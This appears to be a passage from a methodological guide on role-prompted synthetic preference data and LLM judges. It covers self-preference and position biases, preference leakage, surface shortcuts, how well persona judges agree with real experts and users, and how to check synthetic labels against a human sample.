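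Naming the source did change the ratings. They averaged about 4.9 with the words "your own selection" and about 4.5 with "another language model", regardless of which was true. A developer should therefore hide the source of each response from the judge. It makes sense to hide the role too, since a note that one response came from "the doctor" could have a similar effect.

A smaller bias remains between models of the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four judges, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compare responses by other models from the same four families. Every judge saw every combination in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. The table shows the average share of comparisons that each family's responses won, counting a tie as half:

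| Family of the response | With the judge from its own family | With the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Measuring a judge's bias towards its own model family requires comparing different judges on the same responses. Comparing one judge's results across families confuses bias with response quality. By that method, the Qwen judge appears very biased, with 62.0% for Qwen against an average of 46.0% for the other three families, while the Yi judge appears neutral, with 49.7% for Yi against 50.1%. But all the judges rated Qwen's responses as better and Yi's as worse, and with quality held fixed, the two biases are the same size.

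Familiar wording may be part of the cause. Judges gave each word-piece of a response from their own family about twice the probability they gave to one from another family. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61%. They caution that this is a correlation, since whatever makes a text predictable to a judge might also lead the judge to rate it highly.

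In role-prompted data, this bias matters when the two responses in a pair come from different models. In DSP's pairs between two fields, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote both responses, so a general preference for its style can't decide the winner. But in TaP, GPT-4 judged pairs that could include its own answer. A developer can test for the bias by crossing generators with judges, as Awuni and colleagues did. At least two model families respond to the same queries with the same role prompts, and each family judges all the pairs with the source hidden. The developer then checks whether each family's responses win more often when their own family judges.

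### Preference leakage

The bias can also pass through training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students. The judges tended to favour the student trained on their own responses.

To measure this, Li and colleagues compared a student's win rate under the related judge with its average win rate under both judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of that average. The leakage score is the mean of these relative excesses for the two students in a pair. Because the score compares judges on the same student, a student's quality alone doesn't raise it.

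With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so not every combination leaks. The score also depended on the relation between generator and judge. It fell to 8.9% when GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the original judges, and to 2.8% with older models from the same two companies.

The score was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, in which the student imitates the generator's responses, but 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from those choices by DPO. The DPO setup is closer to how developers use role-prompted preference pairs, although the judges here had no role prompts and did not write the responses. A dataset like PERSONA, in which GPT-4 wrote every preferred response, might leak more.

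The remedy is to evaluate the data with a different model family from the one that generated it. If a judge from another family, given PERSONA's profiles, chose the rewrite only 75% of the time, part of GPT-4's 96% would reflect how GPT-4 in particular interprets them. The same check applies to a finished chatbot. If it scores well with "doctor" judges from the generator's family but poorly with those from other families, the developer shouldn't present the higher score as doctors' approval.

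### Surface shortcuts

A reward model can often identify the preferred response from superficial features, such as length, sentence structure or stock phrases. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small text classifier, to identify which of three student models had written a response. It was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance, although the judge models were poor at recognising their own students' responses.

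Judges also react to such features. When Li and colleagues had an unrelated model rewrite the responses to neutralise their style while keeping the meaning, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Length strongly affects some ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

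A developer can test for shortcuts by trying to predict the labels with a model that is too simple to understand the responses. The simplest one uses only the numbers of words, $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma\big(a\,(n_1 - n_2)\big)$$

where training sets the single number $a$. A bag-of-words model uses the count of each word but ignores their order. If $c_{1,v}$ and $c_{2,v}$ are the numbers of times that word $v$ occurs in the two responses, then

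$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_v w_v\,(c_{1,v} - c_{2,v})\Big)$$

where $w_v$ is a weight for each word. Neither model sees the query. The developer has to keep all the pairs for a query on the same side of the split between training and test data, and to shuffle which response comes first.

The accuracy of these models is a baseline for the reward model. Cheng and colleagues' best Academy model with Helpful and Harmless tuning reached 80.9% on its test pairs. If a bag-of-words model reached, say, 78% on the same pairs, vocabulary alone could account for most of the reward model's accuracy. The developer could then repeat the test after deleting the most predictive phrases or having an unrelated model rewrite both responses in a plain style.

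The developer should report the accuracy separately for each source of rejected responses. DSP's role-prompted responses have similar lengths, but its Normal answers, which probably taught one reward model to favour a particular generator, are often shorter. Suppose length predicts 90% of the labels in pairs with a Normal answer and 50% of the rest. Since Normal answers appear in a quarter of the pairs, the overall accuracy would be only 60%, which hides how well length predicts the labels in that quarter.

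The labels may be correct even when the baseline is high. If doctors really do prefer shorter answers, length should predict their choices. But the developer would then be relying on one simple claim about doctors, which can be expressed without 52,000 pairs.

### Swapping the order

The order of the responses affects which one a judge chooses. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. The four judges in Awuni and colleagues' study changed 55.4% of their choices on average, and the Gemma judge changed 78.8%.

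Rates above 50% can't come from simple indecision. Suppose a judge prefers one response and chooses it with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order. It makes two different choices with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.5. Suppose instead that it ignores the content and chooses whichever response comes first with probability $q$. Its choice then changes whenever it picks the same position twice, which happens with probability

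$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

With $q$ at 0.88, this comes to about 79%, the rate for Gemma. Under this model, most labels from a single Gemma run would record which response the developer put first.

Every role-prompted judge should therefore see each pair in both orders, and the developer should report how often the choice changes. Counting a changed choice as a tie removes the effect of position, but also any real preference the judge had. Dropping these pairs may leave only those with the most obvious differences. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the average advantage for a judge's own model family was 6.7 points over all pairs but 21.1 points over pairs where the choice stayed the same. They treat the higher figure only as a sensitivity check, because the more stable judges contribute more of those pairs.

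### Removing the persona

The most direct check on a role prompt is to run the procedure without it. The developer deletes the description of the doctor, keeps the judge, the pairs and the instructions the same, and counts how many labels change. If 7% change, but 4% change even when the original procedure is repeated, the persona affects very few labels. The data presented as a doctor's preferences then mostly reflects the judge's general preferences.

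Such a result is plausible, because in Huang and colleagues' study, removing the persona changed the destinations less than changing the persona's age did. The result isn't necessarily an error, but the developer would have no evidence that the dataset adds anything to a general-purpose one.

When labels are assigned by construction, the run without a persona has to use the same generator as the runs with one. DSP's Normal answers can't serve as this control because they come from a different model. A proper control would send the same 13,000 queries to gpt-3.5-turbo without a role prompt. Pairing those answers with the ones generated under the researcher role would show what the role prompt changed.

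### What the tests cannot detect

None of these tests uses observations of the target community, so each would give the same result whether most family doctors prefer the short advice on ibuprofen or the long explanation.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. If a label changes with the order of the responses, it is unreliable whatever doctors think, but passing every test doesn't make it accurate, because all the models may share the same error. Wang and colleagues found such an error when the four models described life in America as a white person. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to white people's own descriptions. Replacing one of these models with another would not have exposed the problem.

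*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* gives another example, in which LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's self-reports but human ratings of the same responses did not. The paper points out that using several judges, measuring their agreement and reversing the order address differences between judges, not biases they share.

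A set of "doctor" labels could thus stay consistent across nine prompt wordings and three model families, show a reasonable spread of opinion, and be hard to predict from length or vocabulary, yet still misrepresent doctors' preferences. This would happen if all three models had learned from the same textbooks that a good doctor explains everything, but practising doctors had found that their patients were better served by short explanations.

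## Agreement with real experts and real users

Several studies have given the same choices to a model and to the people it was supposed to represent. The agreement rates they report are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that guesses between two responses will match a person half the time, and people don't always agree with each other, or even with themselves. If two doctors pick the same response in 75% of pairs, a model can't be expected to match each of them in 95%.

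### Dietitians and psychologists

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The study used 25 instructions for each field, on topics such as food allergies, diabetes, anxiety and bipolar disorder. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered every instruction. The experts chose the better answer in each of the 25 pairs for their field and explained their choices. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a role prompt telling it to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. Ten lay people per field, recruited online, also judged the 25 pairs.

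| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without a persona, and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with the expert persona, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts, with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 without a persona, and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with the expert persona, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

The role prompt moved GPT-4's choices towards the experts and away from the lay people, as intended, but the change was tiny. All eight figures for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, which suggests one comparison per instruction, presumably with the majority of the group. If so, 68% means 17 out of 25 instructions, and the persona gained agreement on only one more instruction in each field. A sample of 25 is also too small to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 25 runs from about 48% to 83%.

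Szymanski and colleagues report a significant difference between experts and lay people (p < 0.0001). These rates can only produce that p-value if the test treats every judgement as independent. But the 250 judgements are not independent, because they come from ten people judging the same 25 pairs, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The gap between GPT-4 and the experts may be larger than it looks. The experts' 75% probably measures how often two individual dietitians agreed, which is lower than how often one dietitian agrees with the majority. Suppose each dietitian sides with the majority with probability $p$. Two of them then agree with probability

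$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 75% when $p$ is about 85%. If GPT-4's 68% is also agreement with the majority, it falls 17 points short of a typical dietitian, not 7.

GPT-4 often overlooked problems that the experts described in their explanations. Dietitians rejected answers that made misleading claims about carbohydrates or failed to warn a person with diabetes about a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's own explanations tended to repeat details from the instruction or the answer. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often on tone and on whether an answer included advice to see a professional.

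GPT-4 and the experts also judged clarity differently. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts considered how much a client could take in. One psychologist praised an answer as "short, sweet, and to the point" because a long list of symptoms might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

The expert persona may have made this worse. GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists about which answer was clearer 70% of the time without the persona, but only 40% with it. Each field had only about ten such questions, so the drop may come from three of them. But Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the persona led GPT-4 to favour technical answers, much like the judge in the ibuprofen example.

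How well GPT-4 performs as a judge depends on whose preferences it is meant to represent. The experts were choosing answers for clients to read, and the lay people, who resemble those clients more closely, agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. A developer who wants answers that clients like could treat this as a reason to use GPT-4. But a client may like an answer without noticing that its dietary advice is wrong, which is a good reason to ask dietitians.

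Szymanski and colleagues think GPT-4 agreed more with lay people because its preference training relied on them. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. GPT-4 is also old now, and a current model may catch more of the factual errors.

### Individual users

Predicting one person's choices is harder than predicting what a profession tends to choose. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether a model could do it. In 2025, they brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM, the 2023 study that supplied PERSONA's questions. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which, then ranked them:

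- the generic model;
- a model fine-tuned on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants;
- a model fine-tuned in the same way, with an added component learned from the participant's own ratings;
- a model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants did this four times, with a free choice of topic, a topic related to their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing.

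Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics and two texts the person had written in 2023, one about their values and one about how they wanted AI to behave. This is far more information about a real person than the DSP prompts contain. In 2025, 92% of participants agreed that their statement about AI still described their preferences.

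In one condition, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received the same instructions as the person, held its own conversations and then ranked the models. The human baseline is the person's consistency, measured by comparing their ranking with the scores out of 100 they gave the same conversations.

| Agreement with the person's ranking | Chance | GPT-4o after its own conversations | GPT-4o after reading the person's | The person's own scores |
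|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite | 25% | 32.3% | 40.1% | 68.8% |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | 50% | 55.5% | 61% | 78.5% |

Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models form six pairs. If two rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in the opposite order, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Without ties, $C + D = 6$, so the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which gives the last row of the table. That row is the closest to preference data, where each label ranks two responses. Even when given the person's conversations, GPT-4o ordered only 61% of pairs as the person did.

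### How simulated users can be right on average

The same simulated users reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly. Kirk and colleagues estimated popularity with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of more than two items. The simulated and human estimates correlated at 0.98 when GPT-4o held its own conversations and at 0.99 when it read the person's conversations.

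Both results can be true. Suppose 60% of doctors prefer response A and 40% prefer B. A simulator with no information about individual doctors could pick A for a random 60% of them and B for the rest. It would match the overall shares exactly but agree with individual doctors only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time on average.

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it named the person's favourite model 32.3% of the time, little better than guessing. The odds reported for the human rankings imply that people ranked the individually tuned model first in about 33% of trials, the model tuned on pooled preferences in 31%, the generic one in 20% and the prompted one in 16%. Picking at random in these proportions would be right 27% of the time, and always picking the most popular model would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4o had difficulty partly because it ranked conversations the person had never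 seen.

The figure rose to 40.1% when GPT-4o was also given the person's own conversations, so the conversations did contain useful information. But that information could be about the conversations rather than the person. If one model gave a poor answer in a conversation, any reader could predict a low rank for it without seeing the profile.

GPT-4o got the averages right partly because its simulated users favoured longer, more specific and more flattering responses about as much as participants did. Tastes that participants had in common seem to explain much of what they wanted, since tuning a model on each individual's ratings raised scores by only about 1.5 points out of 100 over tuning on everyone's.

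Random ordering also helped, because the simulated users had a strong bias towards the model listed first. After reading the human conversations, GPT-4o ranked that model best in 33.8% of trials and the one listed last in 15.0%. After its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Human participants chose each of the four positions between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order for every trial, so the bias favoured no model over many trials, but it still affected each ranking.

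The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are each based on only four models, so they are weaker evidence than such high values suggest. Two of the models were nearly tied, and GPT-4o ranked them in the wrong order when it read the human conversations. The result shows that simulated users can separate clearly better models from clearly worse ones, which helps in discarding weak candidates.

A simulator that gave every persona the same general preferences would match the average in PRISM-X, because that average covers a mixed population. But it would be wrong about doctors on the questions where doctors differ from everyone else. Matching the PRISM-X average therefore doesn't show that a role prompt will get the average of a profession right.

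Simulated users also chose different topics from human participants. They tended to discuss general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the human participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. Conversations by different simulated users were much more alike than those by different people, most of all when the topic was emotional wellbeing. If personas write the queries as well as the answers, the dataset may therefore leave out much of what the target community would ask.

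Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but basic method, giving GPT-4o a written profile, and that newer methods train simulators on human behaviour. Their results show how well a role prompt alone can work with GPT-4o, and a trained simulator may do better.

### What a profile can predict

When a judge fails to predict someone's choice, the profile may simply not contain the answer. Knowing that someone is a doctor says little about which drinks they like. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this problem persona sparsity. They gave several models a real person's profile and two possible responses, asked which one the person would prefer, and compared the choice with the person's actual answer. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted 80 or more as high. GPT-4 was the best model overall, with these results:

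| Data | All cases | High-certainty cases | Share with high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of chatbot responses (PRISM) | 72.8% | 90.8% | 12% |
| Answers to US opinion surveys (OpinionQA) | 63.5% | 80.4% | 16% |
| Reactions to distressing news articles | 59.1% | 4 out of 4 | 1% |

Agreement was above 80% on the cases that GPT-4 rated as certain, which suggests that a developer can use certainty ratings to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. However, the method depends on which model is the judge. High-certainty answers from GPT-3.5 were barely more accurate than its other answers on PRISM, and no more accurate on OpinionQA.

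High certainty also doesn't mean that the judge learned something from the profile. In another run on PRISM, Dong and colleagues removed everything from the profile except the person's religion. GPT-4 still called 92 cases certain and got 88% of them right. Combining the results at both certainty levels gives an overall accuracy of 72.7% with either the full profile or religion alone. The researchers note that one PRISM response was often so much better than the other that almost anyone would choose it. On the opinion surveys, where neither answer is better in general, the same change lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 58.8%, so the full profile helped a little there.

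Keeping only high-certainty labels could therefore defeat the purpose of a role-prompted dataset. On data like PRISM, the filter would mostly keep pairs on which doctors and other people agree. The labels would be more accurate but would show little about how doctors' preferences differ from other people's.

People who read the same profiles were about as accurate as GPT-4. In 300 cases from the opinion surveys, three crowdworkers predicted the person's answer, and their majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. On high-certainty cases, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 and the crowdworkers in 30 of 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PERSONA's human check relied on the same kind of guess.

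For a developer who would otherwise pay strangers to guess what a group wants, GPT-4 is an adequate and much cheaper replacement. But GPT-4 and the strangers were both wrong in more than a third of cases.

### Demographic groups

Role-prompted data usually represents a group, so predicting each member's opinion may be too strict a test. A persona could be wrong about many individuals and still reproduce the group's spread of opinion. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models and 43,402 human ratings. Annotators had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails on five-point scales. Each model gave a probability to every point on the scale, first without a profile and then with one that stated one or two of four attributes: gender, age, race and education.

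The study scored the similarity between a model's ratings and a group's ratings as

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ is the probability the model gives to a rating of $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's ratings at $k$ or lower. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they lie at opposite ends of the scale.

For example, four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was. Two chose the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. When told in a profile that the annotator was a woman, Llama-70B gave the lowest rating a probability of 84%. The four differences in the formula are 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25, so $s$ is about 0.67, slightly better than the score of about 0.64 without the profile. But the model's prediction reflected almost none of the disagreement among the women.

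Without any profile, most models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and annotators with a college degree better than those with less education. Adding a profile helped nearly all the base models, which have had no instruction tuning. For the instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, the average effect was close to zero, but agreement rose for White people and men and fell for women, Asian people and, most of all, Black people. On offensiveness, instructing the models to answer as a Black annotator lowered $s$ by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one step further from what Black annotators chose.

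The main reason is that the size and direction of the shifts had little to do with the real differences between groups. The table gives some average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the five-point scale is 0.25:

| Task and group | Group's difference from all annotators | Shift when instruction-tuned models received the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
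| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average annotator did, yet giving the models a female profile made them rate comments as more offensive. Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average, but an Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret these shifts as stereotypes. The real differences are also small, at most about a fifth of a step on the rating scale, so a persona can easily exaggerate them.

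Better agreement doesn't prove that the persona conveyed anything about the group either. The models rated the emails as less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58 on average). Adding a profile tended to raise the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings in general, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group actually differed. A developer who sees agreement with doctors rise after adding a doctor persona should therefore check whether agreement with everyone else rose too. In the dietetics and mental health study, agreement with everyone else fell, which favours the expert persona, although the change was very small.

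Using a more capable judge may not solve this problem. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones matched people's ratings better overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between the logarithm of model size and $s$, but across all 23 models, size had practically no correlation with the benefit of adding a profile. A larger model seems better at judging the text, but no better at predicting how a particular group differs from other people.

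These were ratings of single texts, and the profiles did not include occupations. A persona might work better for a profession, whose members share training and written standards, than for a category as broad as women. The reference data also averages only six ratings per text, divided among the groups, so the results are more reliable for averages over thousands of texts than for any single text.

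### Adding more attributes

When a short profile gives poor results, an obvious thing to try is a longer one. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five rating and labelling tasks, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The toxicity data, for example, had eight attributes, including age, religion and political affiliation, which form 255 combinations.

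A few well-chosen attributes helped in some cases. On toxicity, combining sexual orientation and gender identity with political affiliation raised Mistral's agreement with annotators from 0.276 to 0.323 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On a task about emotions, adding age raised its accuracy by 12.9 percentage points. But on politeness, stating just the annotator's race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. Agreement generally peaked at one to three attributes, and the full set was never best.

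Part of this pattern comes from selecting the best-scoring combinations. The best of many combinations will score well partly by luck, so the measured gain over a prompt without attributes is probably too high. The full set doesn't benefit from this selection because there is only one. But on the toxicity task, luck alone would favour combinations of four attributes, since there are 70 of those and only 8 single attributes. The peak at one to three attributes is therefore better evidence that long profiles don't help than the comparison with the full set is.

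The study also gives a reason not to choose attributes by intuition. Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured how much each attribute explained differences between the human annotators, then checked whether the attributes that explained the most were also the most useful in a prompt. None of the 25 correlations, one for each combination of model and task, was statistically significant. With five to nine attributes per task, the test would detect only a strong relationship. Still, a known difference between doctors and other people doesn't establish that putting the word "doctor" in a prompt will reproduce it.

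All of the models were small. The study also didn't report how well the human annotators agreed with one another, so a kappa of 0.32 may be far below what people achieve or fairly close to it.

### Choosing between designs

Commercial design tests are closer to how a developer would use simulated preferences. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) uses 29 preference tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, an online research platform. In these tests, 2,073 people completed 78 tasks, choosing between versions of a web page, a notification, an illustration or a piece of wording. GPT-4.1 received the same images and questions, and a description of the participants.

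GPT-4.1's most popular option matched the participants' in 53% of tasks. This is a weak result, since guessing would match in half of the tasks with two options and a third of those with three. The study doesn't report how often two groups of people would agree, and on close questions the favourite can change from one sample to the next. If 55% of the audience prefers one of two designs, two separate groups of 71 people (about the average per test) would agree on the favourite only 68% of the time. But most tasks were probably not that close. On average, the participants' choices were about as spread out as a 72% to 28% split between two options, and at that split two such groups would almost always agree.

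Detailed personas made no measurable difference to how closely the simulated choices matched the real ones. The two differed significantly in 44% of tasks when the prompt described the participants' demographics, personalities and other known characteristics, and in 46% when it described no specific person.

Whether the model simulated a group or one person at a time mattered much more. In the main version, one prompt described the whole audience, and GPT-4.1 produced answers for 20 participants at a time. When it simulated one participant per conversation, the results differed significantly from the real ones in 91% of tasks, because the simulated participants nearly all chose the same option. A DSP role prompt also simulates one typical person per call.

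The newer GPT-5.2 matched the participants' favourite in 65% of tasks. Kuric and colleagues conclude that it brought no significant improvement, but a 12-point rise is large enough to matter, and 78 tasks are too few to confirm it or rule it out. The data is consistent with newer models getting better at this, though GPT-5.2 still picked the wrong favourite in about one task in three.

The participants and the models also gave different written reasons. Participants compared specific features of the designs, mentioned feelings and sometimes disliked every option. The models often praised general qualities such as clarity, or features that were identical in all the designs. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which has a commercial interest in tests with real participants. The tests also used images, and a model may be better at judging text.

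### Agreement with explicit criteria

Agreement is highest in tests that give the judge clear information about what to look for. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports 97.5% agreement when the judge has explicit criteria. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right 94.6% of the time on a fourth dataset, which contained Reddit posts and personal details of their authors. That was more than 20 points above its result on PRISM.

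The way the pairs were made explains much of this. In the Reddit data, only one response in each pair reflected the profile. Dong and colleagues compare the task to reading a profile that includes "I enjoy outdoor activities" and choosing between a response about hiking and one about watching films indoors. They regard this as closer to following instructions than to predicting a preference. In *Personalized RewardBench*, too, only one response meets the criteria, so the judge just has to identify which one.

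Pairs from ordinary use are rarely so clear. Suppose that in 20% of a developer's pairs only one response meets a doctor's stated criteria, and the judge is right in 97.5% of these. In the other 80%, both responses meet them, and the judge is right 60% of the time. Its overall agreement with the doctor is then

$$0.2 \times 97.5\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 67.5\%$$

which is about what GPT-4 achieved with the dietitians. A very high score on constructed pairs is thus compatible with a mediocre one in practice.

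The high scores still show that a judge can apply a preference reliably once someone has stated it, so much of the difficulty lies in finding out what the preference is. The role prompt "an experienced dietitian" leaves the model to infer it. The ten dietitians' explanations contain criteria that a developer could use instead, such as choosing simple language over extra detail, or rejecting an answer that omits the risks of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. These criteria would cover only what the experts thought to mention, and the developer would still need the experts' choices on new pairs to find out how much is missing.

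## Checking labels against a human sample and correcting estimates

To find out how well role-prompted labels match doctors' preferences, a developer has to ask doctors to judge some of the pairs, but a small human reference sample is enough. At the rates assumed earlier, having three doctors judge each of 200 pairs costs $7,500, compared with $125,000 for having one doctor judge each of the 10,000 pairs. The sample shows how often the synthetic labels are wrong, and the developer can also use it to correct averages calculated from them.

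### Drawing and judging the sample

The developer first writes down whom the labels should represent and how the labels will be used. "Doctors" could mean family doctors in one country or all physicians, and a doctor may prefer one answer for their own reading and another for a patient. DSP does not define the intended reader. If the instructions don't specify these points, the doctors will be answering different questions from one another.

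The pairs have to be a random sample of the data the developer intends to use. If someone picks pairs with an obvious difference, the measured agreement will be higher than the actual agreement on the rest of the data. In DSP, each preferred response appears in four pairs, so the developer should also draw 200 queries first and then one pair for each query, which prevents a single poor response from counting several times.

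At least three doctors then judge each pair independently. They shouldn't see the synthetic label, the role prompts or the names of the models that wrote the responses, and the order of the responses should be random. They should also be able to mark a tie. Showing each doctor a few pairs again some days later measures how often they change their minds.

Before looking at the synthetic labels, the developer measures how often the doctors agree with one another. If two doctors agree on only 55% of pairs, there is little common preference for a label to match. Such low agreement may mean that the instructions are unclear or that the community contains groups with different needs.

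### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges choose the same response. Suppose the synthetic label matches the doctors' majority choice on 136 of 200 pairs, or 68%, the rate GPT-4 reached with the dietitians. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$0.68 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{200}} = 0.68 \pm 0.065$$

so the agreement rate over the whole dataset is probably between 61.5% and 74.5%. Halving the width of the interval would take 800 pairs.

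Cohen's kappa, defined earlier for the PERSONA study, corrects the raw agreement $p_o$ for the chance agreement $p_e$. With two options, $p_e$ depends on how often each judge chooses each option. If one judge chooses the first option with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, then

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If both choose each option half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36. If both choose the first option 75% of the time, $p_e$ rises to 0.625 and the same 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.15.

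For preference pairs, kappa depends on how the developer codes the choices. If the codes are "first" and "second" and the order is random, both judges will use each code about half the time. Kappa is then about $2p_o - 1$, which adds no information to the raw agreement, $p_o$. Coding the same choices as "shorter" and "longer" can be more informative. If the doctors and the model both choose the longer response 75% of the time, a kappa of 0.15 means that most of their agreement could come from a shared preference for longer responses.

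On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but these labels don't show whether a value is good enough for a given task. Agreement between people is a better standard. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three experts score 1,994 answers for how well they matched a known correct answer. They calculated each model's kappa with each expert separately and averaged the results, so that models and experts were compared in the same way. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.80, and 27 of the 54 models came close to that level or exceeded it.

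A developer shouldn't require 0.80 for preferences, because people agree much more easily on whether an answer matches a reference than on which of two good answers is better. The dietitians in the earlier study agreed with one another on 75% of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.5 if their choices were evenly divided.

Han and colleagues also explain why correlation can't replace agreement. In their hypothetical example, a judge scores every answer about 0.3 points too low, and its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a kappa of only 0.45. A constant error like this matters less for preference pairs, because it lowers both scores and leaves their order unchanged. A judge that scored only short answers too low would reverse labels.

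### Agreement within subgroups

An overall rate can hide large differences between types of pairs. Suppose a developer checks 200 pairs from DSP's Academy set with real researchers and gets these results:

| Source of the rejected response | Pairs | Matches with researchers | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 45 | 90% | ± 8 points |
| Another field | 150 | 91 | 61% | ± 8 points |
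| All | 200 | 136 | 68% | ± 6.5 points |

The labels would then correctly show that researchers prefer gpt-3.5-turbo's answers to text-davinci-003's, but would be not much better than guesses on the pairs that could distinguish researchers from managers. The same comparison is useful across kinds of query and across groups within the community, such as rural and hospital doctors.

Agreement estimates for small subgroups are imprecise. With 50 pairs and agreement near 68%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points either way. Developers who expect a subgroup to differ in a way that matters should plan in advance to collect enough pairs from it. Checking twenty subgroups afterwards is likely to turn up some odd results by chance.

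### The alternative annotator test

Agreement rates alone don't justify replacing a doctor with a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the replacement is justified. The test requires at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

The test excludes one annotator at a time and compares that person and the model with the remaining annotators. For each item, whoever matches more of the remaining annotators does better, and equal scores count as a tie. Two proportions follow: $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the excluded person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if the data significantly supports

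$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

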